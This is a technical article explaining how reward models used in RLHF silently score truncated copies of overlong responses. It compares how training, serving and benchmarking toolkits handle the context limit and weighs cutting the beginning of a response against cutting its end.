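# Truncation of overlong responses at a reward model's context limit

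## How a reward model scores a response and what a length limit removes

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use that number to train chatbots to produce high-scoring responses more often. Like any language model, a reward model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a response exceeds the limit, much of the software in use cuts it to fit without warning and scores what remains.

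Truncation is easy to overlook because the reward model outputs a single number whether it scores a whole response or only part of one, and training uses both scores in the same way.

### From human preferences to a score

Language models read and write text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Developers can train a model, called the policy, to write responses that a reward model scores more highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces an early OpenAI project that taught models to summarize Reddit posts, describes RLHF in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples that people wrote. Second, they sample responses from such models, ask people which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and train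 the reward model on many of these preference pairs, each made up of a chosen and a rejected response. Third, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy based on the scores.

For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that the last step tries to raise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL

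where r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The second term only holds the policy back. Anything the policy learns in this step about good and bad answers comes through r, which is why it matters how much of y the reward model gets to read.

A reward model usually starts life as a copy of a language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next token, or add to it, so that the network outputs one number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, explain. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

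P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If two responses have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network until the chosen responses in the data score higher than the rejected ones by suitable margins.

Only the difference between scores matters in this formula, so a single score means little on its own. In the usage example for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2024), the correct answer "1+1=2" gets about −3.28 and the wrong answer "1+1=3" gets about −4.28. The same documentation warns against comparing scores across different prompts. An engineer who finds a −3 in a training log therefore cannot tell from the number whether it describes a whole response or only the first half of one.

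### Where the number comes from

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, computes a vector of numbers at every token position. A classifier reward model uses only the last of these vectors to compute a single number, the score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) writes this score as W · h, where W is a set of learned weights and h is the vector at the final end token, a special token that marks a finished response. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B Reward also uses the vector at the end-of-response token, but converts it into five numbers, one for each quality it rates.

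The last position has a privilege that the others lack. These networks use causal attention: the vector at each position can draw on the tokens before it and on none of those after it. Only at the end has the network had access to everything, so the last token gathers information from the entire response, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) puts it in explaining why its design needs no further averaging over positions. (Generative reward models, which write their judgment as text, have length limits too, but no single position from which software reads a score.)

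Software scores responses in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make all rows equally long, so it must find the last position of each response. Transformers, a widely used open-source library, documents its rule in Hugging Face's *CTRL*, the reference page for an early language model. The classifier uses the last token in each row that is not padding, "as other causal models (e.g. GPT-2) do". If no padding token is defined, it uses the last entry in the row.

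That rule depends only on position, so the token it selects may be an end token or a comma. Small mistakes in finding that position can also go unnoticed. *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* repaired one classifier in the library that counted the real tokens in a sequence and used the count as the position of the last one. This works when the padding is on the right, but with padding on the left, the classifier read an earlier token and returned what Sun, who wrote the fix, calls "silently wrong" outputs. If developers use one token both as padding and as the end marker, the end token counts as padding, and the documented rule selects the token before it.

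*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared reward models (which it calls preference models) trained with and without a special final token on which to predict the score. The models with the token performed better. The paper suggests two possible reasons. First, one or two extra words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it helps to mark where the text ends. Second, without a marker, the model has to predict where the text might end and produce a sensible score at each of those points.

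When a reward model's score is read at an end token, training does not constrain its outputs at other positions, and these can be far from the score. Huang and colleagues printed a small reward model's output at each token of one summary. It starts at −4.87, falls as low as −7.04 among the early tokens, and reaches −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark, and 0.65 at the end token. Only this last value is the score. Across all the models and responses they inspected, the outputs before the end token were almost always negative. They conclude that a response without an end token has an "undefined" reward.

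### What "maximum length" can mean

Model documentation and scripts use phrases like "context length" and "maximum length" for quantities that can differ by a factor of thirty.

One limit is the maximum length the architecture accepts. In its CTRL configuration, Hugging Face calls this number n_positions, sets it to 256 by default, and defines it as the longest sequence the model might be used with. CTRL gives each position its own learned or fixed code, numbered from zero to n_positions minus one, so a token beyond that range has no valid number. Recent models often have a very large architectural maximum.

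Another is the length of the reward model's training examples. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle* (2025) accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but its developers trained it only on conversations of up to about 4,000. It will still score a conversation of 40,000 tokens, though its training examples for the task were at most about a tenth as long. For its 2024 reward model, built on the preceding release of the same Llama base, NVIDIA said that the text "must be within 4096 tokens". The newer model's page gives the training length in a parenthesis after the 128,000 figure, where a user could easily miss it.

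A reward model can still be accurate on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on Reddit posts and summaries in sequences of 638 tokens, then tested them on news articles in sequences of 2,021 tokens. They describe the accuracy on the news articles as very encouraging. The extra length in that test came mostly from the articles, which are part of the prompt, so the test is weaker evidence about long responses.

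The remaining quantity is the length configured in the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) or in the scoring script. This setting determines where the text is cut. The model's publisher can choose any value, and whoever runs the model can choose another, which can cause confusion. For example, the tokenizer of the Ziya reward model, a Chinese project built on Meta's LLaMA family of models, stops at 1,024 tokens. On the model's discussion page, a user, shizhoudong (2023), asked in *tokenizer 的 max-len 为什么不是llama的2048而是1024呢?* why the maximum was 1,024 and not LLaMA's 2,048, and whether the longest training example had been only 1,024 tokens long. The guess is reasonable, but the setting alone cannot confirm it, because a developer could also have chosen 1,024 to protect the model from unfamiliar lengths or copied it from an old script.

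The scoring limit is the largest number of tokens that the reward model is given for the prompt, template and response together. In most pipelines, it is the configured length. Raising it to the architectural maximum stops the truncation, but the model may then score responses at lengths it was not trained on, which can also produce bad scores.

### Stopping the writer and cutting the reader's copy

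The policy has a separate generation limit, which is the largest number of tokens it may write in one response. When the policy reaches this limit, it stops, perhaps in the middle of a sentence, and the rest of the answer is never written. The reward model may well read every token of the unfinished response. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed reward of −1, which avoids using an undefined score and pushes the policy to finish within the limit.

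The policy can finish a response, including its conclusion and end token, that is too long for the reward model's context limit. A user would see the whole response, but the reward model receives a truncated copy. A remedy for responses cut off during generation does not automatically cover this case. Suppose a pipeline gives −1 to every response that lacks an end token. If it checks the policy's original output, a finished but overlong response passes, and the reward model then scores only a fragment of it. If it checks the truncated copy, the same response gets −1 even though the policy finished it.

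The same response can be cut off during generation and again during scoring. A policy may reach its generation limit of 4,000 tokens before finishing a response, and a reward model with a scoring limit of 2,048 tokens then processes only about half of that text.

### The blind spot

Software can shorten an overlong input from either side, and toolkits differ on which side they cut. Right truncation removes the end of the input. Left truncation removes the prompt first and then, if the input is still too long, the opening of the response.

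Let L be the scoring limit, and let T(x, y) be the first L tokens of the text that the software builds from prompt, template and response. The score that reaches training is then r(T(x, y)). If p tokens come before the response, T keeps the first L − p tokens of the response and drops the tail, the part that lies beyond the scoring limit. Take any two responses y and y′ that fill this space and agree on those L − p tokens. Then

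T(x, y) = T(x, y′), and therefore r(T(x, y)) = r(T(x, y′))

whatever follows in either of them. One may end with a correct conclusion and the other with a page of gibberish. Apart from numerical noise in the computation, their scores are equal.

This argument holds for any reward model r. A larger model, or one trained on better preference data, would still give the two responses the same score, because truncation makes its inputs identical. In the extreme case, the prompt alone fills the scoring limit. Then L − p is zero and every response to that prompt gets the same score, so the scores carry no information about the policy's responses.

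A pipeline avoids the problem if the longest prompt, the template and the generation limit together do not exceed the scoring limit:

longest prompt + template + generation limit ≤ scoring limit

The template here includes any tokens that the chat format adds after the response, and the end token must fit too. The summarization pipeline of Huang and colleagues satisfies the condition comfortably. Prompts take at most 512 tokens and responses 53, for a total of 565, and they trained the reward model on sequences of 638 tokens. Before the policy starts writing, they shorten long Reddit posts by dropping the last paragraph, so the policy and the reward model receive the same prompt.

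All of these counts must come from the reward model's own tokenizer, since two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In the same project, the human-written reference summaries run to at most 48 tokens in the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and at most 53 in that of Pythia, the family of models that the reproduction used, which is about a tenth more. A difference of that size matters when a pipeline runs close to its limit. With 1,728 tokens of room for the response, a generation limit of 1,600 can still be too high. If the reward model's tokenizer needs a tenth more tokens than the policy's, the longest responses come to about 1,760 tokens and lose their last sentence or two.

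The figure of 1,728 comes from a case that is useful to work through in full. Take a scoring limit of 2,048 tokens, a prompt and template that together take 320, all ahead of the response, and a response of 3,000. The complete text is 3,320 tokens long. Right truncation keeps the first 2,048, of which 320 are prompt and template, so the reward model reads 1,728 tokens of the response. The other 1,272 tokens, or 42% of what the policy wrote, go unread. (If the software reserves a place for an end token of its own, it reads one token fewer.) The share depends on the prompt as much as on the response:

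| Prompt and template | Response | Response tokens read | Response tokens unread | Share unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| 320 | 3,000 | 1,728 | 1,272 | 42% |
| 320 | 6,000 | 1,728 | 4,272 | 71% |
| 1,020 | 3,000 | 1,028 | 1,972 | 66% |

The last row could describe the same chatbot a few turns later. Earlier turns in a conversation count as part of the prompt, so an answer short enough to fit at the start may be too long later, even though the policy and settings are the same.

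### What the cut does to the readout

Right truncation often prevents the reward model from fairly scoring even the text it reads, because the cut removes the end token along with the rest of the response's tail. The positional rule then selects the last remaining token, and the software returns the network's output at that token as the score.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a public reward model whose tokenizer removed the end token when it truncated long texts. The maintainers of RewardBench, the benchmark that Lambert and colleagues built for testing reward models, were investigating a user's report that a reward model's accuracy changed with the number of examples scored at a time. They printed the raw tokens that several tokenizers produced, including five rows for the model RLHFlow/RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1. In that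 model's vocabulary, 2 stands for both the end token and padding. Three rows began with padding and correctly ended in 2. The other two had no padding at the front, which means that they filled the available width, and they ended in two ordinary tokens, 970 and 473. The tokenizer had cut both texts from the right and had not put an end token back, even though the maintainers had switched on the option that should add one.

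To fix this, they turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left, and results then varied less. Because they made both changes together, we cannot tell how much each one helped. They also thought the truncation fault might be unrelated to the original complaint, so the case is good evidence that the fault occurs in published models, but not of how much damage it does.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a study from Meta, gives a better idea of the damage from truncation, though it was not designed to examine it. Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models on preference pairs and measured how often they scored the right response higher when their output was read halfway through each response. Under causal attention, later text does not affect the output at a given position, so reading the output at the midpoint is the same computation as cutting the response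 there and reading the last token. For a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 92.6% at the end of the response and 51.1% in the middle, where guessing would give 50%. For four models built on the smaller Qwen3 versions, accuracy in the middle was between 48% and 52%. For the two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 60%.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the ordinary model's lack of training in scoring text that stops mid-sentence, rather than from the missing half of the text. Nikulkov also trained a reward model with extra terms in its loss that make the output at every token predict the final score. Built on the same Llama base and given the same first halves, this model chose correctly 84.7% of the time, so the first halves held plenty of evidence about which response was better.

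Nikulkov cut both responses in each pair at their own midpoints, whereas a scoring limit in a real pipeline cuts at a fixed number of tokens, which shortens a long response and leaves a short one whole. Training then compares a proper score, read at the short response's end token, with an output read mid-sentence in the long one. Huang and colleagues found that values before the end token were almost always negative. If that pattern is general, the cut response will tend to lose these comparisons regardless of its content. This would be an unintended penalty on length, and its size would depend on the token at which the cut falls.

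Other software cuts the text and then appends an end token, or reserves a place for one. The score is then read at the kind of position the reward model was trained on, so it is no longer undefined, but it now measures a response that the policy appears to have ended in the middle of a sentence. The reward model may mark the text down as incomplete even though the policy completed it. Or it may give a high score to a fluent, well-organized opening, and the policy then gets full credit for an answer whose conclusion was never checked. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* notes that a late word or two can reverse what a sentence means. Such words would be lost with the tail, and the added end token signals that the response is complete without them. Which of these faults a pipeline has depends on which side its toolkit cuts from and whether it adds the end token before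 or after the cut.

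## What training and scoring toolkits do with an overlong response

Developers usually train a reward model with one program, call it from another during RLHF, and measure its accuracy with a third. Each program has its own length limit and its own rule for handling longer text, and nothing ensures that the rules match.

Many developers use TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on preferences and rewards. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documents TRL's trainer for reward models, and EasyDeL, another open-source library, has a similar one. TRL also has a trainer for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* covers its settings.

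Two other open-source libraries, verl and OpenRLHF, run the whole RLHF loop of writing responses, scoring them and updating the model. *Config Explanation* lists verl's settings, and Hugging Face hosts a copy of an older version of verl's source code. Ding's *Reward Loop* describes the scoring system that is now verl's default. The system sends each text to a server, a program that runs the reward model and returns a score. vLLM and SGLang are widely used servers.

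Outside RLHF, developers score responses to benchmark a reward model or to label a dataset. RewardBench benchmarks reward models. Argilla's *RewardModelScore* documents a step for labeling data in distilabel, a library for building datasets. Some developers also publish a scoring script with their model, including Zhu, Frick and colleagues in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*.

| Tool and version | Stage | Default limit | What happens beyond it | Warning |
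|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL reward trainer, August 2026 | Training the reward model | 1,024 tokens | Drops the whole preference pair | None documented |
| EasyDeL reward trainer | Training the reward model | 1,024 tokens | Drops the example | None documented |
| TRL DPO trainer, August 2026 | Training the policy on pairs | 1,024 tokens | Cuts the end | None documented |
| verl, older reward worker | Scoring during RLHF | Padded length of the policy's batch | Cuts the end, but only if it re-tokenizes the text | None in the code |
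| verl Reward Loop, February 2026 | Scoring during RLHF | None in the request | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |
| vLLM 0.19.0 | Serving a model | The model's maximum | Rejects the request | Error |
| SGLang | Serving a model | The model's context length | Rejects the request | Error |
| Starling 7B and 34B, published scripts | Scoring | 2,048 tokens | Cuts the start | None in the code |
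| RewardBench, after its fix | Benchmarking | None | Scores the whole text | Not applicable |
| distilabel RewardModelScore | Labeling data | None | Scores the whole text | Not applicable |

### Training on preference pairs

TRL's reward trainer drops overlong pairs instead of truncating them. It removes a pair if the prompt plus either the chosen or the rejected response exceeds the length limit. For example, a 900-token prompt with a chosen response of 130 tokens and a rejected one of 100 gives sequences of 1,030 and 1,000 tokens. The trainer drops both, although the second would have fit. Hugging Face had already documented a filter with the same default in April 2025. Developers can turn the filter off by setting the limit to None, which lets the trainer use sequences of any length.

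Unless someone shortened the texts beforehand, a reward model with these defaults is trained only on complete responses, in sequences of at most 1,024 tokens. The developer may not notice how many pairs were discarded, because the trainer metrics that Hugging Face lists include the loss, the accuracy and the lowest, mean and highest scores, but not that number. To find it, a developer has to compare the size of the dataset before and after filtering.

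Length limits for training vary a good deal between toolkits. OpenRLHF's example command for training a reward model sets the maximum at 8,192 tokens, eight times TRL's default.

TRL's DPO trainer has the same default limit as the reward trainer but keeps the first 1,024 tokens of an overlong sequence and drops the rest. This does less harm to the score than the same cut does in a classifier reward model, because DPO does not read its score at a single position. It uses an implicit reward, which compares how likely the policy π and a fixed reference model π_ref are to write the response:

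implicit reward = β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward has one term per token. Cutting off the end of a response removes the last terms and leaves the others unchanged, so the result is still a proper score for the part that remains. However, training no longer compares how the two responses end.

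Some developers ignore the end of a response on purpose. The DPO trainer has an optional setting, ld_alpha, that reduces the weight of the longer response's tokens past the length of the shorter one, so that extra length doesn't dominate the comparison. When it is set to zero, the trainer ignores those tokens completely, and the cutoff is the length of the shorter response instead of a fixed limit.

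The DPO trainer has also had an option called "keep_end", which cuts the start of an overlong sequence. Hugging Face has deprecated it and plans to remove it in version 2.0.0. The stable version in August 2026 was 1.10.0. The documentation is slightly inconsistent. The entry for the length limit still describes cutting from the left or the right, but the next entry lists "keep_start" as the only supported value.

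In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer, a user of TRL 0.16.0, reported that the `keep_end` option could erase a response well under the length limit if another response in the batch was long. The trainer padded every sequence in a batch to the same width and then kept only the last 1,024 columns. In a batch 1,800 columns wide, it would keep columns 777 to 1,800, so a sequence that ended at column 600 would be reduced to padding.

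jdebaer noticed the fault because the log showed NaN ("not a number"), the result of averaging over no tokens. The loss function gave no such sign. It received a log-probability of zero, which is also the value for a response that the policy was certain to write. If the reference model's calculation goes through the same code, it gives zero as well, and the implicit reward is then zero whatever the response says.

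Hugging Face gives no reason for deprecating "keep_end", so it is unclear whether this fault contributed to the decision. In its current documentation, Hugging Face tells developers who write their own batching code to truncate sequences before padding them, which would prevent the fault.

Truncation is easier to notice in models that also take images. An image is represented by many special tokens in the input, and Hugging Face warns that truncation may remove some of them and cause errors during training. It recommends setting the length limit to None for these models. Truncating text causes no error, because the remaining tokens are still valid input.

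### Scoring during RLHF

In verl, the data.truncation setting applies only to prompts, not to responses. By default, verl stops with an error if a prompt exceeds its limit, which is 512 tokens in the example configuration. The user can choose instead to cut the prompt on the left, on the right or in the middle. Cutting in the middle keeps roughly half of the allowed length from each end.

The reward model has a separate setting, reward_model.max_length, which is null by default. The older source code shows how verl used it. If the policy and the reward model had different chat templates (the markers that a chat model expects around each turn), verl's reward worker prepared each text as follows:

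1. It turned the policy's response back into text and removed the policy's end token.
2. It added the response to the original chat and applied the reward model's template.
3. It tokenized the result with the reward model's tokenizer.
4. It cut the tokens to the limit, on the right unless the user had chosen otherwise.
5. It ran the reward model and read the score at the last token that was not padding.

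Any end marker in the reward model's template goes in at step 2, before the cut, so an overlong text loses it.

With the limit at null, the worker used the padded width of the policy's batch. That width is measured in the policy's tokens, but the worker applied it to the reward model's tokens, which can number more for the same text. In verl's example configuration, the prompt and the response can each take 512 tokens, so the width is 1,024 if verl pads both to their maximum. Suppose a prompt and a finished response take up 1,010 tokens. If the reward model's tokenizer needs 10% more tokens, the same text takes 1,111, and the worker removes the last 87 from the response, even though the policy stayed within both of its limits. With a short prompt, the whole text would have fit.

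The worker starts from the original chat, so if a user has let verl shorten long prompts for the policy, the reward model may still receive the full prompt. This leaves less room for the response.

This code doesn't warn the user about the cut. The worker prints the first text in the batch after step 2, so a developer who checks the log sees a complete response. After scoring, the worker assigns the score to the last token of the policy's original response, even when the reward model never received that token.

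If the two templates match, the worker skips all the preparation and passes the policy's tokens straight to the reward model, ignoring `reward_model.max_length`. If a user had set it to 2,048 to keep inputs within the lengths the reward model was trained on, the inputs would not be truncated.

Ding's Reward Loop instead sends a request to a server. In Ding's simple implementation for classifier reward models, the request contains the model's name, the text and a switch called "activation". None of these concerns length, so the server's configuration determines how it handles an overlong text.

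vLLM lets each request specify a maximum number of tokens and a side to cut from, but sets no maximum by default. According to an automated answer in vLLM's *How to to set sample params default for all requests like "truncate_prompt_tokens"*, overlong requests then fail, and a user who wants truncation has to ask for it in every request because vLLM has no global setting. Ding's request does not ask for it, so on vLLM an overlong response should produce an error and not a misleading score.

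When vLLM does truncate, it treats the input as a single sequence. According to another automated answer, in vLLM's *Max_tokens_per_doc support for rerank models*, vLLM cannot limit each document separately when a model compares several. The same would apply to a prompt and response that arrive as one text, so a developer who wants to shorten only one of them has to do it before sending the request.

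SGLang also rejects overlong inputs unless the user starts the server with the "allow-auto-truncate" option. A GitHub pull request fixed a bug that could cause an error even with the option on. SGLang's *Reward models* shows that the server can run Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which is also Ding's example of a classifier reward model. Two teams could therefore use the same reward model with the same verl settings but get different results if only one turned the option on. An overlong response would receive a score based on only part of its text for that team and cause an error for the other.

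Server defaults can also change. In February, *Set --auto-truncate to true by default* (alvarobartt, 2026) switched a Hugging Face inference server from rejecting overlong inputs to truncating them. The aim was to reduce failures when people deploy models without special settings, which is sensible for many uses. But a team that scores responses with such a server could upgrade it and, without changing its own code, begin to receive scores for truncated text instead of errors.

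Verl can also omit text from scoring when no length limit applies. Some training runs produce several outputs for one task, for example when a model works in steps. By default, verl passes only the last output to a classifier reward model. The earlier outputs affect the score only if the last output's prompt includes them.

Generative reward models also need enough room to finish writing their judgment. Ding's example lets the model write up to 4,096 tokens and takes the score from the final paragraph. If the code finds no number there, perhaps because the judgment was cut off, it returns 0, which has the same effect on training as a 0 given by the reward model.

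In one of OpenRLHF's examples, the policy's prompt and response can each take up to 1,024 tokens, for a total of 2,048. Another example trains a reward model on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so a developer who combined the two would use at most about a quarter of that length. OpenRLHF can also call a reward function at a web address. It sends the full text of the prompt and response, so any truncation depends on the code that receives them.

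OpenRLHF offers two penalties for overlong responses, both based on the generation limit. One lowers the reward gradually as a response approaches that limit. The other applies to responses that hit the limit before finishing, and either replaces the reward with a fixed negative value or multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. Neither applies to a finished response that is too long only for the reward model.

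The multiplying version also needs care with a classifier reward model, whose scores are often negative. Multiplying a score of −4 by 0.5 gives −2, which rewards the policy for failing to finish. The fixed negative value can have the same effect if it is higher than the score it replaces.

### Benchmarks and published scripts

RewardBench's maintainers turned truncation off after they found the missing end tokens, and Interconnects published results with and without their fixes. In one set of runs without the fixes, a reward model's agreement with the preference labels on 985 prompts was 43.1% when it scored one example at a time and 47.7% when it scored five at a time. With truncation off and padding moved to the left, agreement for PKU-Alignment's beaver-7b-v1.0-cost stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% across four batch sizes.

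That looks like a large improvement, but another set of runs without the fixes varied by only 1.4 points, and those runs also used the wrong chat template. The maintainers concluded that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable with this kind of measurement. Their decision makes sense even without a precise estimate, because a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model judges responses, and a tokenizer that removes part of a response interferes with that measurement.

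Argilla made the same choice for distilabel, which by default does not truncate and sets no maximum length. Both tools pass the complete text to the reward model, even at lengths it was not trained on.

Unlike most trainers, the script that Zhu and colleagues published for Starling-RM-7B-alpha removes the beginning of an overlong text, keeping only the last 2,048 tokens. This preserves the end token. The script then reads the score at the last token before any padding. *Starling-RM-34B*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, uses the same rule and limit for a larger model.

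### One response under two rules

In the earlier example, a response of 3,000 tokens follows 320 tokens of prompt and template, and the scoring limit is 2,048 tokens. Suppose the user gave the terms of two mortgages and asked which was cheaper. The response copies one interest rate incorrectly at around token 400, works through the payments for many paragraphs, and recommends a mortgage in its last few lines.

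With its limit set to 2,048 tokens, verl's older worker keeps the beginning of the text, so the reward model receives the question and the first 1,728 tokens of the response. That portion includes both the correct interest rate and the incorrect copy, so the model could penalize the mistake. The worker cuts off the recommendation and the end token, so the score comes from a token in the middle of the calculations.

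The Starling script keeps the end of the sequence, removing the 320 tokens of prompt and template and the first 952 tokens of the response. The reward model receives the later calculations, the recommendation and the end token, so the score still comes from an end token, as it should. But the input no longer includes the question or the passage with the mistake. The score can reflect whether the recommendation follows from the figures just before it, but not whether those figures match the user's mortgages.

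Each program removes 1,272 tokens, and the two inputs that reach the reward model share only 776 tokens of the response, about a quarter of it. Any difference between the two scores is therefore weak evidence about the response or the reward model.

RewardBench and distilabel would score all 3,320 tokens of the same text. A vLLM server running a model with a 2,048-token maximum would reject the request. TRL's reward trainer, at its default limit, would drop both the response and the one it was paired with from the training data.

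### How training and scoring rules come apart

The truncation rule is often a line in a script rather than part of the model. In the Starling examples, the script loads the tokenizer of the underlying chat model, Llama 2 or Yi, and then changes its truncation side. Someone who uses the Starling weights but loads the tokenizer with another toolkit does not get that change, so the toolkit may cut from the right or not at all. Even a user who copies the published script exactly cannot be sure that scoring matches training, because the script does not establish which rule Zhu and colleagues used in training.

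Conversely, an unwanted truncation rule can be saved with a model. A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes a language model whose configuration declared a maximum of 262,144 tokens. An instruction in the model's tokenizer file overrode that limit and removed everything after the first 2,048 tokens of every request. The card suggests that the instruction was left over from compressing the model, which commonly involves short sample texts.

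The model in that case was not a reward model, but reward models use the same kind of tokenizer file. A server that rejects overlong inputs would miss the fault if it counted tokens after the tokenizer had cut them, because no input would appear too long.

A mismatch can arise even when both toolkits work as designed. For example, a developer can train a reward model with TRL's defaults and then use it in the older version of verl with different chat templates and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The model was trained only on complete texts of up to 1,024 tokens. During RLHF, it also receives complete texts of up to twice that length, and longer texts cut off mid-sentence. Nikulkov's measurements suggest that an ordinary reward model can do little better than chance when its score is read partway through a response.

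Truncation can also affect DPO-trained models used as reward models. RewardBench includes a script that scores responses with these models by calculating their implicit rewards. If a developer trained such a model with TRL's defaults, the training loss excluded tokens beyond the first 1,024. When an evaluation uses the whole response, the implicit reward includes those later tokens, so part of the score comes from text past the point where the preference data directly influenced training.

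Benchmark results can mislead for a similar reason. RewardBench measures how well a reward model chooses between responses when it can read them in full. A developer may pick a model for its high accuracy on RewardBench, then use it in a pipeline that cuts long responses. The published accuracy, though correct for full responses, does not apply to the scores the model gives truncated responses during training.

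## Cutting the end or cutting the beginning

Cutting the end removes as many tokens as cutting the beginning, so the choice only determines which part of the text the reward model does not receive. Few published sources explain the choice. Hugging Face gives no reason for cutting the end in its DPO trainer, and Zhu and colleagues give none for cutting the beginning in their Starling scripts. The arguments therefore rest mostly on how reward models work, plus a few experiments in which researchers removed part of the input.

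### The case for cutting the end

Right truncation keeps the question, so a reward model can distinguish a relevant answer from a fluent but irrelevant one and check names, figures and instructions against the prompt. It also keeps the opening of the response, where a chatbot often refuses, answers directly or misreads the task. In the running example (a scoring limit of 2,048 tokens, 320 tokens of prompt and template, and a response of 3,000), the model receives the whole question and the first 1,728 tokens of the response.

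Right truncation also leaves the vectors of the remaining tokens unchanged, because under causal attention they don't depend on later tokens. Removing the start changes the remaining vectors, because those tokens lose some of their predecessors. The phrase "the second option" might then refer to a list that the reward model never received.

For DPO, there is a strong reason to keep the start of an overlong sequence. Right truncation only removes terms from the implicit reward, while left truncation also changes the remaining terms, because each token's probability then depends on less text. If the prompt is cut entirely, the trainer compares how likely two passages are without the question, even though people chose between them as answers to it. This would be a good reason to deprecate "keep_end", as Hugging Face has done.

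A classifier reward model benefits less from right truncation, because its score comes from the last position and cutting the end changes which token is there. It would benefit more if developers trained it to predict the final score at every token, as Nikulkov did in one experiment.

Cutting the end is usually what happens when nobody makes a choice. The source code in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a release of Hugging Face's tokenizer library, marks right as the default truncation direction, and PyTorch documents a truncation function with the same default. If the people who train a reward model and the people who run it both leave the setting alone, they cut from the same side, which is a practical benefit even if cutting the end isn't the better rule.

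### The case for cutting the beginning

Left truncation keeps the end token, so a classifier reward model still computes its score there, as it was trained to do. This is probably left truncation's biggest advantage, given how inaccurate Nikulkov's ordinary reward models were when scoring partway through a response.

Cutting the beginning also keeps the conclusion, which in mathematics may be the only part that shows whether the answer is right. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem at the generation limit, where a response that is cut off typically gets a reward of 0 because it has no final answer, even if the complete response would have been correct. Cutting the end to fit the reward model's context limit can remove the final answer even from a response that the policy finished.

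Left truncation works best in long conversations. Suppose the earlier turns take up 2,400 tokens, the latest question 50 and the reply 300, for a total of 2,750. Left truncation removes the oldest 702 tokens and keeps the latest question and the whole reply. Right truncation keeps the first 2,048 tokens, all from the earlier turns, and removes both the question and the reply.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, trained reward models on sequences of at most 512 tokens and cut overlong ones on the left "to keep the response complete as much as possible". They also tested this choice with LLaMA-7B reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. With padding on the right, left truncation beat right truncation on all four of their test sets.

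The padding side also mattered. Left truncation with left padding did about as well as the best setup on the two Anthropic test sets but clearly worse on the other two, including one where it did slightly worse than right truncation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the best setup did best because it matches how LLaMA was originally trained. It may also be that, at 512 tokens, right truncation can remove most of the reply in a long dialogue, leaving the reward model little to learn from. In either case, these results are better evidence about chat data with a short limit than about a 3,000-token answer to a short question.

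The main drawback of left truncation is that it removes the prompt. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, measured the effect by gradually removing the context (the earlier conversation and the current query) from its start. Their reward model, trained on the same Anthropic data, chose the preferred response 72.0% of the time with the full context, 71.9% with half of it removed, 68.5% with 90% removed and 61.8% with 97% removed. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, masked the prompt and response together from the front and found that accuracy fell sharply only after 80% was masked.

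These figures show little apparent harm from left truncation, which Dou and colleagues see as evidence of a flaw in the reward model. They argue that it had learned a shortcut, scoring the response mostly without regard to the context. When they edited the context so that a good response no longer suited it, the response still got a relatively high score. If they are right, removing the prompt does little harm because the model was making poor use of it, and a better reward model would lose more accuracy. Preference pairs may also understate the harm. If both responses address the prompt, a model can often rank them without reading it, but it would have trouble recognizing an irrelevant answer that way.

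In the running example, the response alone exceeds the limit, so left truncation removes the whole question along with the first 952 tokens of the answer. More generally, if L is the scoring limit, p the length of the prompt and template, and n the length of the response, then for any text that is too long:

- Left truncation keeps the whole response if n ≤ L, and removes the whole prompt if n ≥ L.
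- Right truncation keeps the whole prompt if p ≤ L, and removes the whole response if p ≥ L.

Left truncation suits short replies in long conversations. Right truncation suits long answers to short questions, provided the reward model can meaningfully score unfinished text.

How much a missing question matters also depends on the task. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that pick the best of several solutions to a math problem. Without a reward model, a 7-billion-parameter math model averaged 64.4% across four benchmarks. The average rose to 66.5% when a small reward model chose among 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when that reward model was not given the question. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter general model averaged 24.8% alone, 35.2% when a different reward model chose among eight solutions, and 32.2% when that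 reward model was not given the question. Removing half of the solution steps usually did more harm than removing the question, but neither half was consistently more important.

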